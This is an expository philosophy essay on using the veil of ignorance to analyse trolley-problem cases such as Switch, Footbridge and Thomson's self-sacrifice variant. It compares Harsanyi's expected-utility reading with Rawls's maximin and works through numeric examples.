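# The Veil of Ignorance in the Trolley Problem: How to Use It and What It Leaves Undecided

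## The trolley cases, the veil and the bias it targets

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which someone makes a choice without knowing which of the affected people they are. Twentieth-century economists and philosophers used it to compare whole societies, reasoning that someone who might turn out to be anybody has no motive to favour one person over another. The trolley problem is a puzzle about when someone may kill one person to save several in a single emergency. Later writers combined the two by asking what you would want to happen if you did not know which track you were on.

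### Five lives against one

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which examines a principle that Catholic moralists use: a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. She compared the driver with a judge. A mob will kill five hostages unless the judge finds a culprit for some crime. Nobody knows who did it, so he can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. The article also describes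 doctors who could save several patients by killing one man for spare parts, or for a serum made from his body.

Double effect neatly explains the difference. If the man on the narrow track survived by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver would not go on to kill him, whereas the judge needs his man dead. Foot had once found this convincing but came to prefer an explanation based on duties. Negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the driver's case does not show that this is permissible.

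The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in a 1976 paper and gave a counterexample to Foot's answer, which the lecture notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote in full. Frank is a passenger on a trolley whose driver has died of shock. If he does nothing, he fails to help five people but kills no one. Foot's principle therefore forbids him to turn the trolley, just as it forbids a surgeon to cut up a healthy man for his organs. But Thomson assumed that anyone who would let the driver turn the trolley would let Frank turn it too.

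Nine years later, *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) presented the versions that most discussion still uses. In Switch, a trolley is heading toward five workmen. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. You are a passerby who can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In Footbridge, you are on a bridge over the track, between the trolley and the five, and only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley. A very large man is leaning over the railing beside you, and a small shove would put him in its path. In Transplant, five hospital patients will die today without new organs. A healthy young man who has come in for his yearly check-up has the right blood type, and his organs could save all five. He refuses to give them up when the surgeon asks, but the surgeon could kill him and take them anyway.

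Everyone Thomson asked about the driver said that he may turn the trolley, and some said that he must. She thought the bystander may turn it too, though she knew that some people felt uneasy about this. Everyone she asked about the surgeon and about the man on the bridge said no.

This was hardly a survey, but the verdict on Footbridge has held up. According to the New Statesman (2025), most people believe it would be wrong to topple the man. It is less certain whether the pattern is the same everywhere. Natalie Gold reviewed the cross-cultural studies for the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, and its editor, Lillehammer, summarises her finding as limited evidence and a mixed picture. Thomson herself later denied that the bystander may turn the trolley. Kamm (2024) traces this change to the 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley".

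In each of the three cases the agent can bring about what Thomson called "a net saving of four lives", so the number of deaths does not distinguish them. As Lillehammer notes, a trolley problem requires more than a single tragic choice. It arises when two cases involve the same harms but most people judge them differently. Thomson's explanation in 1985 was that the bystander takes something already threatening five people and makes it threaten one instead, and that turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anybody's rights, whereas shoving a man does, even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, because organ failure threatens the five and he would not be making it threaten the young man. Thomson's explanation fitted the verdicts, but she admitted that she did not find it clear why there should be a special permission for redirecting threats.

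### Choosing without knowing your place

The veil has a separate history, and it was first used to compare distributions of income. In 1945 the economist William Vickrey described the idea in one informal paragraph, quoted by Mongin (2001) in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. He imagined asking someone which of several versions of the economy he would like to join, given "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". In 1960 Vickrey retold it as the story of a would-be immigrant who compares communities, knowing the incomes in each but not what his own would be.

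John Harsanyi, another economist, arrived at the same device independently in 1953. It was his first publication, written while he was still a student in Sydney, according to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. He used the device to define moral judgements about social arrangements, as distinct from statements of what suits the speaker, and Mongin reads him as reaching beyond income towards a complete system of ethics. In 1955 Harsanyi added a requirement, absent from Vickrey's version, that the chooser imagine taking on the other person's tastes and attitudes as well as their circumstances. Someone who loathes opera, but might turn out to be an opera lover, has to value an evening at the opera as the opera lover would. Mongin thinks that a chooser who keeps his own preferences, as Vickrey's does, is not detached enough from himself to make a moral judgement.

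The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) described an original position, an imagined meeting whose members agree on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, economy and rules of property. The members do not know their class, their talents, or even what they think makes a life good. Vickrey and Harsanyi had concluded that their choosers would favour the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Rawls argued that his would reject any such principle, insist on equal basic rights, and allow only inequalities that benefit the least advantaged.

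None of them had trolley cases in mind. Rawls said that the idea of a hypothetical contract could be extended to more or less the whole of ethics, under the name "rightness as fairness", but he set that project aside. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) distinguish Rawls's own veil from what they call the idea of the veil, which other writers take out of his theory and apply to whatever question they are considering. Joseph Carens, for example, applied it to migration by imagining choosers who do not know which country they were born in, and he acknowledged that Rawls had not intended this use. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman moved even further from the design of societies by asking people to use the veil to think through particular dilemmas.

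### How ignorance is supposed to help

Cutting a cake illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Ann, who is selfish, is cutting one for herself and three friends. If she picks first, she will cut one huge slice and take it. But if the four of them draw lots for the slices after she has cut, she has only a one in four chance of getting a huge slice, and she can't tell which friend would get it if she didn't. She is still selfish, but she lacks the information she would need to favour herself. If the others have much the same appetite, the cut that suits her will suit them too.

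Someone who cuts a cake into four and receives a slice at random may still cut unequal slices. Her average slice is a quarter of the cake however she cuts it, so if she cares only about the amount she can expect, any cut will do. She has a reason to cut equally if the first mouthfuls please her more than the later ones. For example, if her pleasure is the square root of the slice's percentage of the cake, four slices of 25% give 5 units each. Slices of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4% give 8, 4, 4 and 2, which average 4.5, so she prefers the quarters. Mongin makes a similar point about Vickrey, whose chooser favours equal incomes because economists usually assume that each extra pound brings a little less satisfaction than the one before. Ignorance removes the motive to favour a particular person, but what the chooser then prefers depends on how she weighs chances.

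In Rawls's own example, a man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare be considered unjust. If he knows he is poor, he will most likely propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, he has no special reason to favor either proposal. Knowledge can also lead people to give up too much. The parties to John Locke's social contract know their sex, race and wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, women, racial minorities and men without property could therefore rationally sign away their equal political rights, because they would still gain something from having a government.

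The fault in the cake and tax examples is that people favour themselves, and it is easy to imagine the same fault in the trolley case. If the lone workman controlled the switch, he would probably leave it alone, while one of the five would throw it.

A person can also favour his family or group when he is at no risk himself. Suppose the bystander's brother is the one person on the side track. A veil that hides only the bystander's own identity doesn't prevent this favouritism, since he still knows where his brother is. Harsanyi addressed this in 1953 by requiring the chooser to be ignorant of both his own position and that of those "near to his heart". Paulo and Pölzler likewise say such thought experiments are meant to keep us from favouring ourselves or our loved ones. *Unit 5*, an Oklahoma State University textbook chapter on justice, describes the same worry for a whole society, where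 majorities gang up on minorities when they design the rules.

A person with no stake in the case and no friends on the track may still count some lives for less. He may think, without quite putting it into words, that labourers matter less than passengers. In the summary by Heath (1988), Harsanyi's moral preferences rest on a serious attempt to give everyone's interests the same weight, and the veil is an indirect way of doing this, since I had better take the labourer's death seriously if it may be mine. But not knowing who you are is different from treating people equally. Mongin finds a tension between the two ideas in the literature on Vickrey and Harsanyi, and recommends assuming only the ignorance and then checking whether equal treatment follows.

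In Switch, Thomson's bystander has no selfish interest for the veil to correct, because he just happens to be walking past and the trolley will not hit him. If the veil corrects anything, it is partiality towards somebody on the tracks, or a habit of giving less than full weight to the interests of one of the six.

In that respect the bystander resembles David Hume's "judicious spectator", who puts his own interests aside and considers how an action affects everybody's. Hume explained agreement in moral judgement by supposing that we can all take up this spectator's view. Adam Smith's "impartial spectator" is similar, although philosophers have used Smith's version more to justify moral judgements than to explain how we come to make them. The spectator can know exactly who is on which track. He is impartial because he has nothing to gain or lose, so he must care enough about strangers to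 mind what happens to them. The chooser behind the veil has his own life at stake but does not know which person he is, so self-interest leads him to consider everyone, as sympathy does in Hume and Smith. Rawls went furthest in this direction, stipulating that the parties in the original position take no interest in one another's interests. Harsanyi is harder to place, because he spoke of a "sympathetic but impartial observer" and cited Smith, yet his observer also faces the lottery over which person he will be.

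### Switch behind the veil

To put Switch behind the veil, you usually imagine that you are one of the six people on the tracks, with an equal chance of being each. You know how the tracks run, how many people are on each, and what the switch does, but not whether you are one of the five or the one on the side track. You cannot be the bystander, who is in no danger. You then say whether you want the trolley turned.

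| | You are one of the five (chance 5/6) | You are the one on the side track (chance 1/6) | Your chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bystander turns the trolley | You live | You die | 1/6, about 17% |
| The bystander does nothing | You die | You live | 5/6, about 83% |

Turning the trolley raises your chance of survival from one in six to five in six. If you want above all to stay alive, you will want the bystander to throw the switch, and so will the other five, who are equally ignorant and have the same wish. These figures hold only if whoever is in the trolley's path is certain to die. Foot remarked that this is rarely so in real life, since the man on the narrow track might find something to cling to.

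## Who stands behind the veil and what is hidden from them

To use the veil, you first list the positions you might turn out to occupy. The list for Switch included the six people on the tracks but left out the bystander, the only person who has to make a decision. He has nothing at stake, so it is not obvious why he should imagine being one of the six.

### A bystander with nothing to lose

A bystander with no stake in the six claims may still need help weighing them. Suppose he cares about all six people equally. He might decide to save as many as he can. Or he might reason that each person has one life to lose and nobody will lose five, and therefore toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. The American philosopher John Taurek defended the coin toss in 1977. Few people seem to agree with him. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of lay attitudes to rationing in newborn intensive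 care, the overwhelming majority of respondents chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than one. Still, a bystander who tosses a coin isn't favouring anybody, so telling him to be impartial won't change his mind.

Behind the veil, you have an 83% chance of surviving if the bystander turns the trolley, 50% if he tosses a coin, and 72% if he draws one of the six names from a hat and saves everyone on that person's track. So the veil does provide a way to weigh the claims, and it favours saving the larger number.

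Taurek could reply that this assumes what he denies, that five people's deaths are a greater loss than one person's. Behind the veil, a person naturally adds up her chances of dying, since each possible death would be her own. On the real tracks, the deaths happen to different people. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but Taurek would still have to explain why the bystander should toss a coin when all six people, not knowing their places, would have asked him not to.

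The bystander can also use the veil without pretending that he is in danger. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes Rawls's choosers as agents or trustees, who look after other people's interests without knowing those people's age, sex or religion. The bystander could think of himself as the trustee of one person on the tracks, without knowing which, and he would reach the same figures.

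### Six positions or seven

A trustee for the people on the tracks still ignores what the choice does to the bystander, who has to throw the switch and then live with having killed someone. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, expresses the hope that this would be extremely traumatic for anyone who did it. If that counts as a harm, there are seven positions to consider, those of the six people on the tracks and the bystander.

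Let death be a loss of 1, having killed somebody a loss of *k*, and having stood by while five people died a loss of *s*. The total loss to the seven people is then 1 + *k* if the trolley is turned and 5 + *s* if it isn't. If you are equally likely to be any of the seven and you judge by the average loss, you want the trolley turned unless *k* is greater than *s* by more than 4. For example, if having killed is as bad as being dead and having stood by is no loss at all, the totals are 2 and 5, and having killed would have to be worse than four deaths to change the result.

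The extra burden of killing matters more when the numbers on the two tracks are closer. With two people on the main track and one on the side track, that burden would have to be worse than one death to justify not switching. With one person on each track, any extra burden is a reason to leave the switch alone.

It is hard to say what *k* should include. Some of the bystander's distress would be the shock of seeing a person die, which he would suffer either way. The rest would be guilt, and how much guilt he ought to feel depends on whether he did wrong, which is the question the exercise was meant to answer. Counting the guilt he would in fact feel gives a squeamish bystander a stronger case for doing nothing than a callous one. And someone who refuses to throw the switch because he thinks it is murder is objecting to the act itself, not to the distress he would feel afterwards.

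Including the agent can also require sacrifices of him that most people would let him refuse. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) imagines that turning the trolley away from the five would break the bystander's back. Moral theories that do not always require the best outcome allow him to refuse. But behind the veil, you might be any one of the five or the bystander, so you face a one in six chance of a broken back if he acts and a five in six chance of death if he doesn't. You would want him to act, and the calculation gives him no permission to refuse.

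If the bystander belongs on the list because the choice affects him, so do the families of the six people on the tracks. If each of the six has four close relatives, there are now 30 positions, leaving the bystander aside. Turning the trolley means one death and four bereavements, and doing nothing means five deaths and twenty bereavements. Your chance of dying is much smaller than before, but death and bereavement are each still five times as likely if the bystander does nothing.

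Suppose the man on the side track has ten close relatives and the five have none. If bereavement is half as bad as death, turning the trolley does harm equal to 1 + 5 = 6 deaths and leaving it does harm equal to 5, so from behind the veil you would let the five die. Many people would find that unfair to the five, whose lives seem to count for less because nobody will miss them. You could exclude all relatives from behind the veil for this reason, but you would be making a moral judgement before applying the veil.

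Including the wider public behind the veil can change the result even more. Someone who works on a quiet siding because trolleys don't go there would be less safe if bystanders regularly diverted trolleys onto it. In a town of a million people, if each person lost more than the equivalent of a four-in-a-million chance of death, the total loss would outweigh the four lives saved. One unreported turn of a switch seems very unlikely to cause a loss that large, but a known policy of turning trolleys might.

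A workable test for who stands behind the veil is to list everyone whose prospects differ between the options. If you compare the options by average outcome, including an unaffected person does no harm, because they add the same amount to both sides. Leaving out an affected person can reverse the result.

### When the bystander could pay

In Switch the bystander cannot save the five by sacrificing himself. Thomson added that option in her 2008 paper by placing him on a second side track, to the left. Di Nucci quotes her three options in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*: the bystander can do nothing and let five die, throw the switch to the right and kill one workman, or throw it to the left and kill himself.

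Thomson thought that the bystander may not throw the switch to the right, which would kill someone else. In her view, a person who wants to do a good deed and could make the sacrifice himself may not force it on somebody else. She compared the bystander to a person who wants to give to Oxfam but steals the money because he doesn't feel like using his own. She thought the bystander would be doing something worse, because he would be taking a life. But she also thought that morality does not require him to die for five strangers, so he may do nothing.

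Thomson then went back to Switch, where the bystander can't turn the trolley onto himself. Most of us would not do so even if we could. Thomson argued that a bystander who would not have given up his own life cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman give up his. If the bystander is one of the few who would have, he still can't assume that the workman is equally generous, and the workman has no duty to agree. Thomson didn't much admire such generosity, and said she would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little. She concluded that the bystander must let the five die in either case.

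Putting all seven people behind the veil gives a very different ranking. The table uses an equal chance of being each of them and leaves out the burden of having killed.

| What the bystander does | Who dies | Your chance of dying | Thomson's view in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The five | 5/7, about 71% | Permitted |
| Turns the trolley right | The workman | 1/7, about 14% | Forbidden |
| Turns it left | The bystander | 1/7, about 14% | Permitted, not required |
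| Tosses a coin between right and left | The workman or the bystander | 1/7, about 14% | Forbidden |

Doing nothing, which Thomson always permits, is by far the worst option from behind the veil. The other three are equally good. If you count the burden of having killed, turning left is slightly better, since nobody has to live with having killed another person. The figures don't reflect the difference between giving up your own life and taking someone else's, because you don't know which life is yours.

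They do not support tossing a coin either. Shaver (2011) reports in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson thought it unfair to impose a 0.5 risk of death on the workman for the sake of something the bystander need not do. Others have suggested that the bystander must at least give the workman an equal chance. But if you are behind the veil and as likely to be the bystander as the workman, a rule that always kills the workman is no worse for you than a rule that decides by coin toss. The actual workman, however, knows where he is standing, and he might reasonably prefer a real chance of surviving to the equal chance imagined behind the veil.

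Kamm rejects Thomson's argument on other grounds. She separates imposing a burden on somebody from demanding that he volunteer to bear it. A country may draft soldiers even though none of them would have volunteered or had a duty to. Impartiality requires only that, if the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman, he accept that someone else may turn it onto him. William FitzPatrick proposed a similar principle in 2009, under which I may sacrifice you if I recognise your equal right to sacrifice me if our positions were reversed. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, calls this the law of the jungle, because it lets whoever happens to be at the switch take advantage of being there. This complaint has force against a bystander who knows he is at the switch, but much less behind the veil, where you might as easily be the person he kills.

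Thomson's step from three options back to two is the weakest part of her case. Shaver imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five people. Such a person may have no business blackening someone else's toenail, but he ought to do so anyway, because five lives depend on it. His unwillingness is a fact about his character and doesn't change the reasons for acting. Kamm points out that an option can be wrong simply because a better one is available. Killing a murderer is wrong if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg, but it may be right if you couldn't.

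People's answers seem to shift after they have considered the third option, sacrificing themselves. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser asked visitors to an online survey about a case with this option, and 43% said the bystander should kill the workman, 38% said he should kill himself, and about 19% said he should do nothing. Di Nucci then asked 152 people about both this kind of case and Switch, in different orders. In Switch, 67% said they should turn the trolley when that case came first, compared with 39% when it followed the case in which they could sacrifice themselves. A third group first read a version with one stranger on each side track, and 56% of them said they should turn the trolley in Switch. That group had only 32 people, so the gap between 39% and 56% could be chance, and some of the drop from 67% to 39% may come from reading any three-way case first.

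One explanation Di Nucci considers is that people who have just pictured themselves on a side track identify with the workman there. If so, they have imagined only one of the six positions in Switch. The veil requires considering all six, and someone who stops at the most vivid one will get a different answer.

### Thin and thick veils

Once the list is complete, you have to decide how much the chooser knows about it. Paulo and Pölzler describe a thin veil as one that hides facts about yourself, such as your age, sex, wealth, health and religion. A thick veil also hides basic facts about your society, including its wealth and population. Rawls used a thick veil that also hid any basis for working out the odds of each position. His choosers keep general knowledge of psychology, economics and the other sciences.

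Harsanyi could not have hidden so much from his chooser, because to work out an average she must know what each position is like and how likely she is to occupy it. Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, trace his result to the assumption that she is equally likely to occupy any position, and to comparisons of how well off different people are.

Rawls had reasons to withhold that information. Suppose 95% of a society belongs to one religion. A chooser who knows this, but not her own faith, has a 95% chance of being in the majority, and she might gamble on a rule that lets the majority suppress the rest. Without the proportions, she can't calculate her odds. Rawls also wanted principles that would be fair between generations, so he hid from the parties which generation they belonged to. Finally, he wanted a definite result. Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller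 Okin's "Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice"*, quotes his worry that benevolent choosers with full knowledge would face a situation too complex for any definite theory.

A thick veil makes Switch very hard to answer. You would know that a trolley is coming, that there are people on both tracks, and that a bystander can turn it, but not which track has more people or how likely you are to be on either. You could still consider a rule such as "send the trolley where there are fewer people", but without odds you could not show that it improves your own chances. How to choose without odds is a question about decision rules.

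Writers who apply the veil to particular dilemmas therefore tend to use a thin one. Paulo and Pölzler note that these later versions also usually ask what we ourselves would endorse, whereas Rawls asks what rational representatives of free and equal people would choose. A thin veil makes sense for Switch, since the case is about five lives against one. But the thin veil is Harsanyi's setup, so anyone who uses it can't claim Rawls's authority for the result.

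### Heads of families

Even Rawls's thick veil could not correct a mistake in the list of positions. Rawls described the parties in the original position as "heads of families". Abbey explains in *Feminist Interpretations of John Rawls* that he did this to solve a problem about future generations, because people with descendants would take an interest in what came after them. But this made the choosers something other than ordinary individuals, and the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in 1989 that they were in no position to settle questions of justice inside the family.

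In a small example of how this can bias the result, every household has two adults and an income of 100. Under one arrangement the head gets 70 and the other adult gets 30, and under another they get 50 each. If you know you will be a head and look only at your own share, you prefer the first. If you might be either adult, your average income is 50 under both. But with the square roots used for the cake, your average satisfaction is 6.9 under the first and 7.1 under the second, so you prefer the equal split.

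Rawls supposed that his heads of families cared about their families, and he took it for granted that the family was just. Okin objected that this left nobody behind the veil with a reason to question whether the family was just. She proposed dropping the assumption that the parties are heads of families, hiding each party's sex from them, and applying the principles of justice to family life as well. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she implied that the parties would still choose Rawls's two principles, but that these would be inconsistent with traditional family roles.

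The same error is easy to make in the trolley problem. Suppose you list one spokesman for each track instead of one position for each person. You then have an even chance of being on either track, so your chance of dying is 50% whether or not the bystander turns the trolley. The four extra deaths drop out of the calculation, even if each spokesman cares deeply about everyone on his track.

Okin's repair was incomplete too. Jaggar reports that critics found it still missed injustices involving class, race, disability and sexual orientation. She argues that the original position has no principled way to identify which groups matter or rank their disadvantages, so its users can always overlook someone. A trolley case involves fewer people than a society, but the user still decides whom to include. The user can add the workman's ten grieving relatives to argue that the bystander should leave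 the switch alone, or omit them to argue that he should throw it.

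## Choosing the odds and the decision rule

After you list the six people in Switch and hide from yourself which one you are, you still need a way to compare what might happen to you if the bystander turns the trolley with what might happen if he doesn't. The earlier comparison of 83% and 17% survival chances assumed that you are equally likely to be each of the six and that you want the option with the better chance of living. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) says that the usefulness of the original position "crucially depends on its being combined with a satisfactory decision rule". Harsanyi and Rawls both put their choosers behind a veil, but they reached different theories of justice, largely because they disagreed about the odds and the decision rule.

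### From equal chances to average utility

Harsanyi's argument has come to be called the impartial observer theorem. It starts from the claim that your moral preference between two societies is the one you would have if you didn't know your place in either. Harsanyi then represents this ignorance as a lottery. In a society of *n* people, you have a 1/*n* chance of being the best off, a 1/*n* chance of being the second best off, and so on down to the worst off. You value each place as the person in it would. Finally, you choose between these lotteries by expected utility: you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If *u*₁ is the utility of the first person's life under some arrangement, *u*₂ that of the second, and so on, the arrangement is worth this much to you:

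(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

This is the average utility of the society's members, so a chooser who cares only about herself, but might be anyone, ranks societies as a utilitarian does. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* gives a two-person example. Ann and Bob each have 2 units of well-being under one distribution, while Ann has 4 and Bob has none under the other. A chooser with an even chance of being either person expects 2 units under both, so Harsanyi concludes that the distributions are equally good.

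The utilities come from choices between gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. To put an outcome on the scale, we first fix the two ends, say death at 0 and a full, healthy life at 1. If she finds losing a leg for certain as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a full life and a 30% chance of death, then life without the leg has a utility of 0.7 for her.

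The move from ignorance to equal chances is easy to attack, because not knowing which of two things is true is different from knowing that they are equally likely. Mongin thinks this is the more vulnerable of the two steps that lead from impartiality to equal chances. Harsanyi also defended the equal chances in another way, as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight at the outset. This reading suits Switch better, since nobody drew lots for places on the track. But a chooser who adopts it has put equal treatment into the lottery and can't claim to have derived it from ignorance.

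Another gap, which Mongin found, is that even two choosers who know everything about other people's tastes may disagree about whose life is better. In his version of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Unless all choosers rank such lives the same way, they get different averages. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough, because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. The problem is less serious in Switch, since presumably all six people would rather live than die. Still, if you set everyone's death at 0 and everyone's life at 1, you have already judged that the six lives are worth the same.

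### Is it utilitarianism?

The main dispute about the theorem is whether these averages are the ones that utilitarians care about. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, or how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi adds up numbers derived from people's choices between gambles. For any one person, the two scales put outcomes in the same order but may space them differently. Suppose a woman would accept at most a 15% risk of death to save her leg. Her choices give life without the leg a utility of 0.85. But perhaps she dislikes gambling for such high stakes, and her life without the leg would go only 72% as well as her life with it. The theorem gives no reason to replace 0.85 with 0.72, even though a utilitarian may have no reason to use 0.85.

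The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed this objection. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes it as the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory only ranks outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion also needs meaningful distances between them. Rawls similarly complained that these utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, which he said have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the utilities show how much people want things. If a man pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000, he is accepting terrible odds, but probably because he badly needs a large sum and will hardly miss a small one.

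In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against the objection that he confused his own scale with an exact scale that "well-being" already had. She argues that before the 1940s the word was probably not that precise. People could say that one life went better than another, but nothing settled whether the gap between two lives was exactly twice the gap between two others. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make the word precise, and the objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem doesn't fix how much one person's utility counts against another's and so supports at most a weighted sum.

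Her defence clears Harsanyi of a mistake, but someone at the switch can't use it to choose a scale. The choice can matter when the injuries on the two tracks differ.

### Choosing without odds

Rawls rejected the assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, quotes his stipulation that the parties "ignore estimates of likelihoods not supported by particular facts". Estimating your chance of being a particular person means trying to recover information that the veil is supposed to hide. On Gustafsson's reading, Rawls had no objection to probabilities that have a basis in fact, such as the risks a society's members will face, and objected only to treating possibilities as equally likely because you have no reason to think otherwise. In Switch, you know that five people are on one track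 and one is on the other, but no fact supports the assumption that you are equally likely to be any of them.

Rawls appealed to maximin instead of expected utility. Maximin is the rule that you should choose the option whose worst outcome is best. He didn't think it suited every choice. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) lists the three conditions that he thought made it appropriate in the original position: the parties can't assign probabilities, they don't much care about gaining more than they can guarantee themselves, and every other option might leave them far below that level. A party who could be sure of a decent life under one constitution but might end up a slave under another has good reason to be cautious.

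Rawls also considered how people would feel once they knew their places. According to Buchak, Rawls argued that utilitarianism places an extreme psychological demand on the worst off, who must accept having less so that people who already have more can gain. Under maximin, the better off must also give something up, but they remain better off.

Harsanyi replied with an example. You live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there tomorrow. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires you to stay, however safe flying is and however much you want the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Rawls agreed that maximin is irrational as a general rule for taking risks, so the example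 doesn't settle whether the rule suits the special conditions of the original position.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first bet, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least a half, and if you take the second, as at most a half. Similarly, someone who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if she were nearly certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that. His argument seems to prove less than he wanted, because a person who picks a bet arbitrarily has hardly estimated anything. But it does raise some difficulty for Rawls, because if assuming equal odds needs a justification, so does following a rule that amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain.

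Another of Harsanyi's examples is closer to a trolley case. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. If you give priority to the worst-off person, the cancer patient gets the drug. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi found this astonishing, since a health service has to make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

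Harsanyi has a point about hospitals, but Rawls's answer rules out applying his argument for maximin to the trolley problem, an emergency involving six people. Anyone who uses maximin there has to defend it independently.

### Five lives against one

If death has a utility of 0 and survival a utility of 1 for each of the six people in Switch, your expected utility equals your chance of survival. That chance is 5/6 if the bystander turns the trolley and 1/6 if he does nothing.

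Maximin doesn't distinguish between the options. Somebody dies either way, so the worst position is worth 0 whatever the bystander does. This would still be true if there were a thousand people on the main track. The situation doesn't meet Rawls's third condition, because neither option guarantees you anything better than death.

Leximin breaks the tie by moving up from the worst position. If the bystander turns the trolley, the six positions from worst to best are worth 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If he does nothing, they are worth 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The worst positions are equally bad, but the second worst is life in one case and death in the other, so leximin favours turning the trolley. It doesn't require odds, but it does require the list of positions, so it wouldn't help behind a thick veil. Gustafsson notes that Rawls accepted leximin in 1971 and later claimed that the difference between it and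 maximin doesn't matter in practice. The difference does matter in Switch, because maximin leaves the bystander's two options tied.

So far we have applied maximin *ex post*, to what happens to people. We can also apply it *ex ante*, to their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, which according to Gustafsson is what Rawls intended for society. In Switch, the workman has no chance of surviving if the bystander turns the trolley, and the five have none if the bystander does nothing. If the bystander tosses a coin to decide, everyone has a 50% chance. This makes the worst prospect as good as it can be, so *ex ante* maximin has the strange result of recommending Taurek's coin toss.

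But once the coin lands, somebody's chance of surviving is back to zero, and another toss would raise it to 50%. If the bystander applied the rule again each time, he would have to keep tossing until the trolley arrived. Gustafsson describes a similar defect in a choice between two social systems. The first gives Alice and Bob 4 units of well-being each. The second gives one of them 9 and the other 1, with equal chances, so each can expect 5. *Ex ante* maximin ranks the second system higher. Once everyone knows who has lost, however, it recommends switching to a fallback that gives both of them 3, less than the 4 they turned down. If they foresee this, they can choose the first system at the start, but they still get less than the 5 they could have expected by sticking with the second.

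### Five legs against one life

In another version of the case, if the bystander leaves the switch alone, the trolley will take a leg from each of the five but kill nobody. If he turns the switch, the trolley will kill the workman on the side track, and the five will be unhurt. We assume that life with one leg is worth 0.7.

| | Your prospects | Worst position | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
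| The bystander turns the trolley | 5/6 chance of a full life, 1/6 chance of death | 0 | 0.833 |
| The bystander does nothing | 5/6 chance of losing a leg, 1/6 chance of a full life | 0.7 | 0.750 |

The last figure is (5 × 0.7 + 1)/6. Expected utility favours turning the trolley, because losing a leg is 30% as bad as death, so five lost legs are as bad as one and a half deaths. Maximin forbids turning it, because the worst that can happen to you is death if the trolley is turned and the loss of a leg if it isn't. Leximin gives the same result as maximin because these worst outcomes aren't tied.

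The result for expected utility depends heavily on the value of life without the leg. If that value is *v*, the options are equally good when (5*v* + 1)/6 = 5/6, so the break-even point is 0.8. Above 0.8, you would want the bystander to leave the switch alone. On this scale, a value of 0.8 means you would accept up to a 20% risk of death to save your leg, which seems a lot. Someone who would accept a risk of 10% at most has a value of 0.9, and her expected utility is 0.917 if the bystander does nothing, compared with 0.833 if the bystander turns the trolley. So a utilitarian doesn't necessarily have to turn the trolley to save five legs.

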